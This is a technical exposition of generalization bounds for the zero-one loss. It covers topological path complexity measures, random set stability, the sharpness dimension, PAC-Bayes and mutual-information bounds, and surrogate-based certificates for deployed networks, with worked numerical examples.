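With the zero-one loss, each model has a list of n zeros and ones recording which training examples it gets wrong. The distance ρₛ between two models is the share of examples that exactly one of them gets right, so it is a multiple of 1/n. When r is below 1/n, every ball of radius r contains only models with the same list. The covering number N(r) is therefore the number of different lists, which stays constant as r shrinks. Since ln(1/r) grows without limit, the ratio in the definition of the dimension goes to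 zero.

This happens for every set of models. A network that can fit any labelling of the training set can produce all 2ⁿ lists, but the dimension is still 0, the same as for a single model.

The theorem still holds in this case because it allows only sufficiently small radii. For a chosen ε > 0, the proof replaces ln N(r) with (dim + ε) · ln(1/r), which is valid only when r is small enough to make the replacement at least as large as ln N(r). If the dimension is 0, this requires ε · ln(1/r) ≥ ln N(r). The bound therefore still depends on the number of lists, because more lists require a smaller r. For the network with all 2ⁿ lists, the bound exceeds 1.

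A real optimizer takes finitely many steps, so the dimension of its path is 0 for any loss. With 5,000 iterates, for example, the covering number stays at 5,000 once r is smaller than the smallest distance between any two of them. With the zero-one loss, the dimension is 0 even on a continuous path.

### Lifetime sums and positive magnitude

Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the dimension with quantities that remain informative on finite paths. They also generalised the Lipschitz condition. For a pseudometric ρ on the parameters, a simple version of their condition is

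(1/n) · (|ℓ(w; z₁) − ℓ(w′; z₁)| + … + |ℓ(w; zₙ) − ℓ(w′; zₙ)|) ≤ L · ρ(w, w′)

The full definition also allows other kinds of average. A loss that is L-Lipschitz in the parameters satisfies the condition when ρ is the ordinary distance. When ρ is ρₛ, every loss satisfies the condition with equality and L = 1.

The zero-one loss therefore satisfies the condition if we define the distance with the zero-one loss itself. Two classifiers on opposite sides of a decision boundary can have almost identical parameters, but if they disagree on one training example, their distance is 1/n. As with the discrete metric earlier, we change the distance to fit the loss. The theorems also require a bounded loss and a technical condition on how the distribution of the path varies with the training set. The latter condition holds if the data can take only countably many values, each with positive probability.

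One of their complexity measures is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the points of the path with the smallest total length. For 0 ≤ α ≤ 1, the lifetime sum Eα adds up the α-th powers of the edge lengths, so E₁ is the total length of the tree. Writing I for the total mutual information, Theorem 3.4 in the paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

G(W) ≤ 2B · √(2 ln(1 + K · Eα)/n) + 2B/√n + 3B · √((I + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

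where K = 2 · (2L√n/B)^α.

A short proof links the tree to the covering number. We pick as many points on the path as possible that are all more than r apart, and call their number m. Balls of radius r around these points cover the path, since otherwise we could add another point. Any tree that connects the m points has m − 1 edges, each longer than r, so its lifetime sum is at least (m − 1) · r^α.

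The spanning tree of the whole path also provides a way to connect the m points. Walking around the tree, using each edge twice, and skipping all other points gives a route whose α-th powers add up to at most 2Eα. Therefore

N(r) ≤ 1 + 2Eα/r^α

Setting r = B/(2L√n) turns 2/r^α into K, and the remainder 2Lr becomes B/√n.

The other measure is positive magnitude, which acts as an effective number of points at a chosen scale s > 0. To compute it, give each point a of the path a weight b(a) such that, for every point a,

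Σ over points c of exp(−s · ρ(a, c)) · b(c) = 1

Then add up the positive weights. For two points at distance ρ, each weight is 1/(1 + exp(−sρ)). The total is close to 1 if the points are close together compared with 1/s, and close to 2 if they are far apart. In the corresponding theorem, the terms before the information term are

(2/s) · ln PMag + sB²/n

where PMag is the positive magnitude after multiplying all distances by L.

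Suppose there are 5,000 iterates and n = 50,000, and each step changes whether the model gets a different training example right. By the end, the model's correctness has changed on about 10% of the training set. Under the zero-one distance, the iterates behave like equally spaced points on a line, 1/50,000 apart. The magnitude of points on a line is exactly 1 plus the sum of tanh(s · gap/2) over the gaps between neighbours. The last column below leaves out the information term.

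| Complexity measure | Value | Bound from complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Box-counting dimension | 0 | not informative |
| Number of different lists of errors | 5,000 | 0.037 |
| Lifetime sum E₁ | 0.10 | 0.036 |
| Positive magnitude at s = 923 | 47 | 0.027 |

If the positive magnitude equals the number of iterates, the best scale is s = 923 and the bound is 0.037, the same as from counting. The two geometric measures can improve on the count when many iterates make nearly the same errors, but the logarithms in the bounds keep the improvement small.

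### Counting the models

The second row of the table comes from the covering version of the theorem by Andreeva and colleagues, which has a remainder of 2Lr and a complexity term of 2B · √(2 ln N(r)/n). With the zero-one distance, we can let r go to zero. The remainder disappears, and N(r) is the number of different error lists, which is at most the number of iterates T. For T = 5,000 and n = 50,000,

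2 · √(2 ln 5,000 / 50,000) ≈ 0.037

With a thousand times as many iterates, the term is 0.050. Bounding the complexity of the zero-one losses on a finite path therefore does not require a Lipschitz constant.

A direct proof gives better constants without any covering. If the path came from an independent training set, Hoeffding's inequality and a sum over the T models would bound all their gaps at once. Adding the information term gives, for any loss between 0 and B,

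G(W) ≤ B · √((ln T + I + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

The next table evaluates both versions for the accuracy gap with δ = 0.05. The information term is in nats.

| Information term I | Covering theorem as r → 0 | Direct count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

The number of models has little effect, so the bound depends almost entirely on I. If each of the 50,000 labels is a fair coin flip and the path reveals them all, I is at least 50,000 · ln 2, or about 34,700 nats. The direct count then allows an accuracy gap of 59 points, which is consistent with the memorising classifier's gap of 50 points.

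For plain SGD, the quantity I can even be infinite. Suppose we train a linear classifier with the logistic loss, one example at a time, on inputs from a continuous distribution in two or more dimensions. Each step moves the parameters parallel to a training input, so with probability 1, two points on the path differ by a multiple of a training input. If the path came from an independent training set, this would have probability 0, so the ratio in the definition of I is infinite.

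Computers store inputs with finite precision, which makes I finite, but I can still be far too large for the bound to be useful. Andreeva and colleagues know of no method for computing I for the path of a large network. They aim to show that the complexity measures correlate with the gap, not to compute the whole bound.

### Stability of the whole path

Tuci and colleagues (2025) replaced the information term with a form of stability. Suppose we replace J training examples and train again with the same random choices. An algorithm is random set stable with parameter β if every rule for picking a model from the original training path has a matching rule for the new one, such that the losses of the two models on any example z differ by at most βJ on average over the algorithm's randomness. The matching rule must not depend on z.

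Their main lemma bounds the expected worst gap. For any J that divides n,

E[G(W)] ≤ 2 · E[Rad_J(W)] + 2Jβ

where Rad_J is the Rademacher complexity of the path's losses on J fresh examples. The idea is that a path trained without a certain group of J examples is independent of them, so the usual random-sign argument applies to that group. Stability then limits how much the path changes when those examples return to the training set. With J = 1 and a single model, the lemma gives an ordinary stability bound up to a factor of 2. With a fixed class of models, β is 0, and J = n gives the ordinary Rademacher bound.

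For a path of T models and losses between 0 and 1, Massart's lemma bounds the first term by 2 · √(2 ln T/J). A larger J makes this term smaller and the stability term larger. With T = 5,000, n = 50,000 and β = 1/n, J = 2,000 is close to the best choice and gives a bound of 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. The direct count with I = 0 gave 0.011, but I = 0 requires a path independent of the data. The best J is of order β^(−2/3), so the bound is of order β^(1/3), or n^(−1/3) if β is proportional to 1/n. Tuci and colleagues accept this slower rate to avoid an information term that could be infinite.

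The reasoning so far requires a small β but not a Lipschitz loss. With the zero-one loss, the all-or-nothing argument extends to whole paths. If the algorithm is deterministic and β is below 1, then for every model on either path, the other path must contain a model with the same loss on every z. So, as before, all training sets produce the same collection of classifiers.

For randomised algorithms, β can lie between 0 and 1. The earlier bound, based on the chance that SGD never picks the replaced example, also covers whole training paths. For 5,000 steps with random picks and n = 50,000, it gives β ≤ 0.095, which is far too large for the lemma to give a bound below 1.

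To get a smaller β, Tuci and colleagues use the distance between the two runs. If the k-th iterate has argument stability d_k and the loss is L-Lipschitz in the parameters, their Lemma 3.2 gives

β = L · (d₁ + … + d_T)

The sum appears because the rule may pick a different iterate in each run, and the average of the largest distance is at most the sum of the average distances. This sum can be large. In the earlier SGD example for convex losses, with L = 1 and a step size of 0.01, d_k is 0.02 · k/n, and β adds up to 5.0 over 5,000 steps.

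For that example, the step-by-step proof reduces β from 5.0 to 0.002. It limits the largest distance over the whole path to 0.02 times the number of times SGD picks the differing example, and that number averages 0.1. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound on the worst gap is still about 1.2 with the best J, so even a bounded Lipschitz loss gets no useful guarantee here.

### The Lipschitz constant of a finite path

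To bring lifetime sums and positive magnitude into this framework, Tuci and colleagues assume that the loss is Lipschitz on the path:

|ℓ(w; z) − ℓ(w′; z)| ≤ L · ‖w − w′‖ for all w, w′ in W and every z

The Lipschitz constant may differ from run to run, but it must hold for every example z because the Rademacher complexity in their lemma uses fresh examples. For the same reason, they use the ordinary distance between parameters and typically do not cover the pseudometric ρₛ. The survey by Leroux and colleagues states one of these theorems with a data-dependent dimension, but the original theorem uses the ordinary dimension.

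This assumption looks as if it excludes the zero-one loss, but on a finite path every bounded loss satisfies it. Let Δ be the smallest distance between two different iterates. Two losses between 0 and B differ by at most B, and two different iterates are at least Δ apart, so

L = B/Δ

works for every z. The counterexample with parameters ε/2 and −ε/2 needed ε to become arbitrarily small, which can't happen among finitely many points. For the zero-one loss, no smaller constant works if the two closest iterates disagree on some possible example.

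In the lifetime-sum bound, this constant costs little. The theorem bounds the expected worst gap by

β^(1/3) · (2 + 2B + 2B · E[√(2 ln(1 + K · Eα))])

with the same K as before. For α = 1 and L = B/Δ, the product K · E₁ equals 4√n · E₁/Δ. Every edge of the spanning tree is at least Δ long, so E₁/Δ is at least T − 1. With n = 50,000 and T = 5,000, the logarithm is therefore at least 15.3, compared with ln 5,000 = 8.5 for a plain count. If the edges are on average 100 times as long as the shortest one, it rises to 19.9.

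The difference is small after taking the square root. For B = 1 and β = 1/n, the bound is 0.41 if all edges have length Δ. For a loss with L = 1 and edges of length 0.01, the same formula gives 0.36. But the geometry no longer improves the bound for the zero-one loss, because the product K · E₁ can't fall below the value for equally spaced points. Applying Massart's lemma to the T models gives a better bound without any Lipschitz constant.

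The same constant is useless in Lemma 3.2, because there L multiplies β directly instead of appearing inside a logarithm. In the SGD example, no step is longer than 0.01, so Δ is at most 0.01 and L is at least 100. This would raise the lemma's value for β from 5.0 to at least 500, and the sharper value from 0.002 to at least 0.2.

The substitution is invalid because the lemma compares iterates from different runs, while the constant B/Δ holds only for pairs on the same path. Two iterates from different runs can be much closer together than Δ and still disagree on an example. A valid constant would require a positive minimum distance between all the parameter vectors that any training set could produce, but that minimum is zero if the parameters vary continuously with the data. Rounding the parameters to a grid of spacing 10⁻⁷ would make this distance positive, but L would then be 10⁷.

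The finite path therefore controls the complexity term for the zero-one loss, but not the stability term. The earlier argument that few labels flip when few examples have scores near zero does not help, because random set stability must hold for every z, including an example between the two decision boundaries. Tuci and colleagues suggest extending other notions of stability, such as Lei and Ying's averaged version, to paths.

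### The sharpness dimension

*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, April 2026) gives a bound that again uses infinite sets and the ordinary Lipschitz condition. The paper studies training with large step sizes. Along a direction with curvature h, a gradient step of size α multiplies a small displacement by 1 − αh. If αh is above 2, the displacement grows, but the shape of the loss further away can keep the run within a bounded region. The optimizer then keeps moving around a set called an attractor instead of settling at one point.

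To measure the dimension of this set, they use the matrix of derivatives of one training step, which for gradient descent is the identity minus α times the matrix of second derivatives of the empirical risk. Its singular values are the factors by which the step stretches or shrinks small displacements. Let λ_k be the expected value of the largest logarithm of the k-th singular value anywhere on the attractor, with λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ and so on. Let j be the largest number for which λ₁ + … + λ_j is not negative. If j is at least 1 and smaller than the number of parameters, the sharpness dimension is

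j + (λ₁ + … + λ_j) / |λ_{j+1}|

For example, suppose there are three directions in which αh is 2.2, 0.1 and 0.5 everywhere on the attractor. The step multiplies the lengths of displacements in these directions by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5, whose logarithms are 0.18, −0.11 and −0.69. The first two logarithms add up to 0.08 and all three to −0.62, so j is 2 and the dimension is 2 + 0.08/0.69 ≈ 2.11. Small two-dimensional areas can persist on this attractor, but three-dimensional volumes shrink.

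The proof covers the attractor with ellipsoids whose axes follow these stretching factors and shows that the sharpness dimension is at least the box-counting dimension. The rest is the covering argument. With high probability, for all small enough r,

G(W) ≤ 2Lr + 2B · √(4 · dim · ln(1/r)/n) + (I + ln(1/δ))/√n + C · B²/√n

where dim is the sharpness dimension and C is a constant. The information term is less favourable than in the earlier bounds, because I is outside the square root. With n = 50,000, an I of 224 nats is enough to raise the bound above 1. An appendix gives a version that uses random set stability instead.

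The sharpness dimension can also be large. A direction with αh = 0.000001 shrinks displacements by only one part in a million per step, so it takes about 182,000 such directions to offset one that stretches displacements by a factor of 1.2. Networks often have many nearly flat directions, and a dimension of 182,000 would make the bound useless at n = 50,000.

The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded and L-Lipschitz in the parameters for every example, which excludes the zero-one loss. It also requires the training step to be twice continuously differentiable, which excludes ReLU networks. The constant B/Δ can't replace L here, because an attractor with infinitely many points in a bounded region has points arbitrarily close together, so Δ is zero. If a decision boundary passes between such points for some example, the zero-one loss is not Lipschitz on the attractor.

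## Random noise and bounds that ask only for a bounded loss

Averaging the zero-one loss over Gaussian noise added to the parameters makes it a Lipschitz function of those parameters. On an example z, the averaged loss is the probability that the noisy classifier gets z wrong, which changes gradually as the parameters move. PAC-Bayes and mutual-information bounds also work with randomised parameters and require only a bounded loss. All of these guarantees apply to the noisy model, so extending them to the model people deploy requires a further step.

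### Averaging over Gaussian noise

Let ξ be a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, one per parameter, and let s > 0 be the standard deviation of the noise. The averaged loss is

ℓ̄(w; z) = E[ℓ(w + sξ; z)]

Now compare two parameter vectors w and w′ at distance r. Both averages are of the same function, which takes values between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most the total variation distance between the two Gaussian distributions. The event on which these distributions differ most is that the noisy vector lands closer to w than to w′. Its probability is Φ(r/(2s)) under the first distribution and 1 − Φ(r/(2s)) under the second. Therefore

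|ℓ̄(w; z) − ℓ̄(w′; z)| ≤ 2Φ(r/(2s)) − 1 ≤ r / (s√(2π))

The last step holds because the standard Gaussian density never exceeds 1/√(2π), so the averaged loss is 1/(s√(2π))-Lipschitz in the parameters. This constant does not depend on the number of parameters, because the two distributions differ only along the line from w to w′. It is about 4 for s = 0.1 and about 40 for s = 0.01. The averaged loss is also smooth, with a second derivative of at most 0.49/s² in any direction.

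This fixes the last step of the SGD stability proof. In the earlier logistic loss example, replacing one training example moved the parameters by at most 0.004 on average. If we add noise with s = 0.1 after training, the expected accuracy gap of the noisy classifier is at most 4 · 0.004 = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. The all-or-nothing argument does not apply because predictions are now random, as they were under differential privacy.

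### What the noise costs

For a linear classifier we can compute the average exactly. The noise adds s · (ξ · x) to the score, which is a Gaussian number with standard deviation s‖x‖. On an example with margin m, the noisy classifier is therefore wrong with probability

ℓ̄(w; z) = Φ(−m / (s‖x‖))

With ‖x‖ = 1, the slope at m = 0 is exactly 1/(s√(2π)) in absolute value, so no smaller Lipschitz constant works in general.

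Suppose all inputs have length 1, and training ends with a margin of 0.5 on 98% of the training messages and 0.05 on the other 2%. Without noise, the training error is zero. The table shows the noisy training error plus the stability bound from the SGD example.

| Noise s | Lipschitz constant | Bound on the accuracy gap | Noisy training error | Bound on the noisy error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
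| 0.01 | 40 | 16 points | 0.0% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.6 points | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 points | 16.5% | 16.8% |

With little noise the Lipschitz constant is too large, and with a lot of noise the classifier itself gets worse.

For linear classifiers, a bound on the noisy error rate also gives a bound for the noise-free classifier. If w gets an example wrong, the example's margin is at most 0, so the noisy classifier is wrong on it at least half the time. The error rate of w is therefore at most twice the noisy error rate, or 4.4% for s = 0.1. The ramp loss of width 0.1 gives a similar bound of 5%, the sum of its 1% average on the training set and its 4-point bound on the gap. For a neural network, the factor of 2 applies only to the majority vote of the noisy networks, which can differ from the network without noise.

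### The PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes bound compares two distributions over parameters. The prior P must be fixed without looking at the data on which we evaluate the bound, whereas the posterior Q can depend on that data in any way. Write R(Q) and Rₛ(Q) for the population and empirical risks averaged over parameters drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average, over draws from Q, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

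R(Q) ≤ Rₛ(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

The proof starts from an inequality that holds for any function h of the parameters:

E_Q[h(w)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(h(w))]

The inequality holds because the right-hand side minus the left is the divergence of Q from the distribution obtained by reweighting P in proportion to exp(h(w)), and a divergence is never negative.

Now let h(w) = n · kl(Rₛ(w)‖R(w)), where kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the divergence between two biased coins. For a fixed w, the empirical risk is an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1. Maurer proved in 2004 that the expected value of exp(h(w)) over training sets is then at most 2√n for n ≥ 8. Since P does not depend on the data, this remains true when we also average over P. By Markov's inequality, E_P[exp(h(w))] exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. Because kl is convex, we can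 move the average over Q inside it, which gives

kl(Rₛ(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ κ, where κ = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

The simpler bound above follows from kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(p − q)².

At no point does the proof compare the losses of two nearby models, so it needs no Lipschitz condition. The distance between parameters matters only through the divergence. If P and Q are Gaussians with the same standard deviation s in every direction and centres w₀ and w, then

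KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2s²)

In the linear example, let w₀ = 0, ‖w‖ = 1 and s = 0.1. The divergence is 50, and with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05 the accuracy gap is at most 2.4 points. The noisy training error was 0.6%, so the noisy error rate is at most 3.0%.

The kl form is better when few training examples are wrong. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, prove that it implies

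R(Q) ≤ Rₛ(Q) + κ + √(2κ · Rₛ(Q))

This lowers the bound in the example from 3.0% to 1.1%, and doubling the new bound gives 2.2% for the classifier without noise. Unlike the stability bound, this result does not depend on how w was trained.

### Minimising the bound by gradient descent

Since the bound holds for every Q at once, we can choose the Q that minimises it. For a neural network, Q is usually a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation for each parameter, and gradient descent adjusts both. The jump in the zero-one loss is again a problem for this optimisation.

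The noisy error rate has a useful gradient, but the standard method of estimating that gradient fails with the zero-one loss. The method draws a noise vector ξ and differentiates the loss at w + sξ. This derivative is zero for almost every draw, so the estimate is zero too. In the linear example, the true slope at margin 0 is −4 for s = 0.1. Differentiating before averaging misses this slope because all of the change in the error rate comes from draws that cross the threshold.

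Another estimator, ℓ(w + sξ; z) · ξ/s, uses only the value of the loss and is correct on average, but its variance is high. With a million parameters, a single draw that gives a wrong label produces a vector of length about 1,000/s, while the true gradient is never longer than 0.4/s.

For linear classifiers, sampling is unnecessary because the formula Φ(−m/(s‖x‖)) has an ordinary gradient. García-Pérez and colleagues credit Germain and colleagues with minimising a bound this way in 2009. For neural networks, most papers replace the zero-one loss with a surrogate during training. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) uses the logistic loss divided by ln 2. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) uses cross-entropy, but raises any probability below 0.00001 to that value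 and divides the loss by ln(100,000) ≈ 11.5 so that it lies between 0 and 1.

After training, both papers return to the zero-one loss to compute the final bound, because a bound on the surrogate may give only a loose bound on the error rate. This requires only counting errors, which they do on 150,000 networks drawn from Q, with an allowance for sampling error. For one convolutional network on MNIST, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report a bound of 0.0078 on the rescaled cross-entropy. Multiplying this by 11.5 and dividing by ln 2 gives a bound of 13% on the error rate, compared with 1.55% from using the zero-one loss directly.

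Minimising the bound with a surrogate also strikes the wrong balance between fitting the data and staying close to the prior. García-Pérez and colleagues observed that the error rate was roughly proportional to the rescaled cross-entropy during training, so they estimated the ratio as they trained and multiplied the gradient of the cross-entropy by it. With their most direct objective, this reduced the error bound on MNIST from 35.6% to 32.5%, although the cross-entropy bound rose from 0.165 to 0.205. Tuning the weight of the divergence term by hand gave a slightly lower error bound of 31.5%.

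### Bounds computed for neural networks

Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first error bounds below 100% for neural networks with far more parameters than training examples. They trained each network with SGD on 55,000 MNIST images to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, then searched around the solution for a Gaussian that minimised the PAC-Bayes bound. They centred the prior at the random initial weights.

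| | One hidden layer, 600 units | Two hidden layers, 1,200 units each | One hidden layer, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 471,000 | 2,384,000 | 472,000 |
| Training error after SGD | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Training error with noise | 2.8% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
| Test error with noise | 3.4% | 3.5% | 50.3% |
| KL divergence | 5,144 | 8,558 | 201,131 |
| Bound on the error rate | 16.1% | 22.3% | above 100% |

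The divergence of 5,144 is about 0.01 nats per parameter. A parameter adds nothing to the divergence if its mean and standard deviation match the prior's, so parameters with little effect on the predictions add almost nothing. With random labels the divergence is about 40 times as large, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues improved these figures by training the centre of the prior on half of the data and computing the bound on the other half. For ten-digit MNIST, the bound for a convolutional network fell from 21.7% with a random prior to 1.55%, close to its test error of 1.04%, and the bound for a fully connected network fell from 31.6% to 2.79%. On CIFAR-10, the best bound was 16.7%, for a 15-layer network with a noisy test error of 14.8% and a prior trained on 70% of the training data.

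When the prior is trained on data, the theory has less left to explain. In the CIFAR-10 result, the centre of the prior already had a test error of 14.9%, and the later training barely moved the distribution. García-Pérez and colleagues argue that the method then amounts to a more complicated form of ordinary testing on held-out data. With priors that use no data, their best CIFAR-10 bound is 73.8%, for a four-layer network with 9,946 parameters, compared with an error rate of 90% for random guessing. They doubt that PAC-Bayes bounds in their current form can explain why deep learning works, because the divergence penalises the number of parameters too heavily.

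### Mutual information

PAC-Bayes bounds hold for one training set with high probability. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, bound the expected gap over all training sets instead. Their bound uses the mutual information I between the training set S and the trained parameters w, which is the average divergence between the distribution of w given S and its overall distribution. The path bounds of the previous section used the largest log-ratio instead of this average, which is never larger. For any loss between 0 and 1, including the zero-one loss,

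|E[R(w) − Rₛ(w)]| ≤ √(I / (2n))

The proof again compares the real situation with one in which w and S are independent. In the independent case the gap has mean zero, and by Hoeffding's lemma the expected value of exp(λ · gap) is at most exp(λ²/(8n)) for every λ. The inequality from the PAC-Bayes proof then gives λ · E[gap] ≤ I + λ²/(8n), and λ = √(8nI) gives the tightest bound on E[gap].

If training picks one of k classifiers, the mutual information I is at most ln k. For 1,000 classifiers and 50,000 examples, the expected accuracy gap is at most 0.8 points. Xu and Raginsky also treat infinite classes by splitting the data in two. They use one half to reduce the class to a finite list, as in Dagan and Feldman's algorithm, and the other half to select the classifier on that list with the fewest errors. For VC dimension V and halves of size n/2, the expected gap on the selection half is at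 most √(V · ln(n/2 + 1)/n). With V = 10 and n = 50,000, this bound is 4.5 points.

Guaranteeing a small gap with high confidence can take many more examples than guaranteeing a small expected gap. With I = 50, the expected accuracy gap is at most 5 points for n = 10,000. To keep the gap itself within 5 points with 95% confidence, the corresponding theorem of Xu and Raginsky requires about 800,000 examples.

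For ordinary training, I is often infinite, as it was for whole paths. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* notes that this happens if the parameters are a deterministic function of the data and both are continuous. The random order in which SGD picks examples does not make I finite, because it can produce only finitely many results from any one training set.

The bound can fail in this way even for a simple rule, such as a classifier that puts its threshold at the mean of n Gaussian training inputs. The mean is an exact function of the data, so I is infinite, even though each input has little influence on the mean. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, instead use the information between the parameters and each single example. Here that is about 1/(2n) nats, which limits the expected accuracy gap to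 about 1/(2√n), or 0.2 percentage points for n = 50,000. They present the single-example terms as easier to estimate than I, though in a large network each term still involves a distribution over millions of parameters.

### Adding the noise only in the proof

Adding noise during training makes I finite. Suppose each SGD step adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to every parameter, as in stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. By the chain rule for mutual information, I is at most the sum of the information that each step adds. A step of size α with a gradient of norm at most L adds at most α²L²/(2s²) nats. This argument requires the training loss to be Lipschitz, but the evaluated loss only has to be bounded. Dupuis and colleagues (2024) use a related argument to bound the largest generalization gap at any point in a noisy training run.

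With α = 0.01, L = 1 and s = 0.01, each step adds at most 0.5 nats. After 10,000 steps, I is at most 5,000, which limits the expected accuracy gap to 22 percentage points for n = 50,000. But by then the noise has accumulated to a standard deviation of 1 in each parameter, unless later gradient steps correct some of it. A sharper version of the bound replaces L with the distance between the gradients of the training loss and the population risk. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Trajectories are Generalization Indicators*, point out that we cannot compute the population gradient.

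People mostly train without such noise. According to Fu and colleagues, Neu and colleagues extended the method to plain SGD in 2021 by constructing an auxiliary noisy process. SGD runs as usual, and the proof follows a second sequence of parameters, equal to the real ones plus accumulated noise. If e is the noise at the end, then

R(w) − Rₛ(w) = [R(w + e) − Rₛ(w + e)] + [R(w) − R(w + e)] + [Rₛ(w + e) − Rₛ(w)]

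The mutual-information bound limits the expected value of the first bracket, assuming only that the loss is bounded. But the argument still uses smoothness in two places. SGD computes its gradients at the real parameters, not the noisy ones, so the information bound has to account for how much the gradient changes between them. If the training loss is β-smooth, the change is at most β times the length of the noise.

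The last two brackets measure how much the noise changes the evaluated loss. If that loss is β-smooth, each bracket is at most βds²/2 on average for d parameters with final noise s, because the first-order effects of symmetric noise cancel. No such bound holds for the zero-one loss. We can measure the noise's effect on the training set by drawing noise and counting errors, but for new data we need to know how many examples have scores near zero.

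For linear classifiers with inputs of length 1, we can reuse the earlier assumption that at most a fraction 0.2 · t of fresh messages have scores within t of zero. Noise of standard deviation s then changes the population error rate by at most 0.08 · s, which is 0.8 percentage points for s = 0.1. Without such an assumption, the virtual noise leaves the same problem as the last line of the stability proof.

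### From the certified model to the deployed one

We can bound the deployed model's error by adding its rate of disagreement with the certified model to the certified bound, as in the earlier inequality of Bazinet and colleagues. For example, the 600-unit network of Dziugaite and Roy has a test error of 1.8%, and its noisy version has a test error of 3.4%. With two labels, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 5.2% of inputs. Adding this to the noisy version's certified bound of 16.1% gives a bound of about 21% for the original network, ignoring the sampling error in the test figures.

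Bazinet and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and held out about 10,800 and 9,000 images, respectively, to measure disagreement. From the number of disagreements, they computed an exact binomial upper limit on the true disagreement rate. For example, with no disagreements among 10,800 images, the limit is 0.04% at 99% confidence.

One surrogate is a network trained on a random part of the training set and tested on the rest. Another comes from Pick-To-Learn, a sample-compression method. It depends on only a small subset of the training examples, and its bound accounts for how the method chose them. A third comes from model compression, which limits the number of bits needed to describe the network. The PAC-Bayes surrogate is a noisy network with a pretrained prior. The table gives bounds on the error rate of the original network, averaged over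 five runs.

| Surrogate or method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset, tested on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Model compression | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Norm-based bound, no surrogate | 3 × 10⁸ % | 4 × 10²¹ % |
| Test error of the original network | 0.5% | 5.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the PAC-Bayes surrogate has a certified error rate of 14.0%, so disagreement accounts for the other 14.1 points of the bound. Some disagreement is unavoidable when the original network is more accurate than its surrogate. The bound counts each example that the surrogate gets wrong and the network gets right twice, once as an error and once as a disagreement, so even a perfect network would get a bound of about twice the surrogate's error rate.

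The best bounds in the table come from testing a surrogate on labelled examples it did not train on. The original network may train on those examples, which is an advantage over an ordinary test set. But the images used to measure disagreement must be new to both models. If those images have labels, as the CIFAR-10 images do, we can test the original network on them directly. With 9,000 images and an error rate of 5.8%, this test would give a bound of about 6.4% at 99% confidence. The method is therefore most useful when new inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive.

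Cross-entropy is harder to handle in this way than the zero-one loss. Bazinet and colleagues make it bounded by mixing a small constant into the predicted probabilities, but its slope in those probabilities can still reach about 10,000. With that slope, an average difference of 0.001 in the probabilities guarantees only that the losses differ by at most 10, which is more than the maximum loss of 9.2. They therefore compare the two models' cross-entropy losses directly, on labelled held-out data.

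The Huber loss, whose Lipschitz constant is only 0.2 in this setting, allows the use of unlabelled data. This version was applied to two language models that classify Amazon reviews, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with each surrogate trained to imitate the original model. The loss can't exceed 0.18. The bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT, against a test loss of 0.012, and 0.152 for GPT-2, against a test loss of 0.010.

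Bounding the disagreement between two models is also useful when neither has a useful bound on its own error. Bazinet and colleagues compared the same language models with versions whose weights they had rounded to 4 bits. For the better of the rounding methods they tried, the disagreement bound was about 2%, so rounding changes the error rate by at most about 2 percentage points.

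## Which loss the experiments use

Theorems that need a Lipschitz loss do not cover the accuracy gap, but their accompanying experiments often measure it because people care about the error rate. Researchers studying training paths have handled this mismatch in three ways. Some computed the complexity measure from cross-entropy and compared it with the accuracy gap, some used the zero-one loss for both the measure and the gap, and some reported the loss gap alongside the accuracy gap.

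### Complexity from cross-entropy, gap from errors

In 2023, Dupuis and colleagues used cross-entropy to measure distances between models, because with the zero-one loss the dimension of the training path would always be 0. They compared the resulting dimension with the gap between training and test accuracy. They trained each network with plain SGD until it converged, then recorded the parameters over 5,000 more steps. They repeated this for every combination of six learning rates and six batch sizes.

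The recorded models form a finite set, which has dimension 0 for any loss, so the researchers treated it as a sample from a longer path. To estimate the path's dimension, they drew k of the points and computed the total length E₁ of the minimum spanning tree. If the points fill a d-dimensional region evenly, neighbours are about k^(−1/d) apart, and E₁ grows like k^(1 − 1/d). Plotting ln E₁ against ln k then gives a line with slope m = 1 − 1/d, so the estimate, known as the persistent homology dimension, is 1/(1 − m). For example, a slope of 0.5 gives a dimension of 2.

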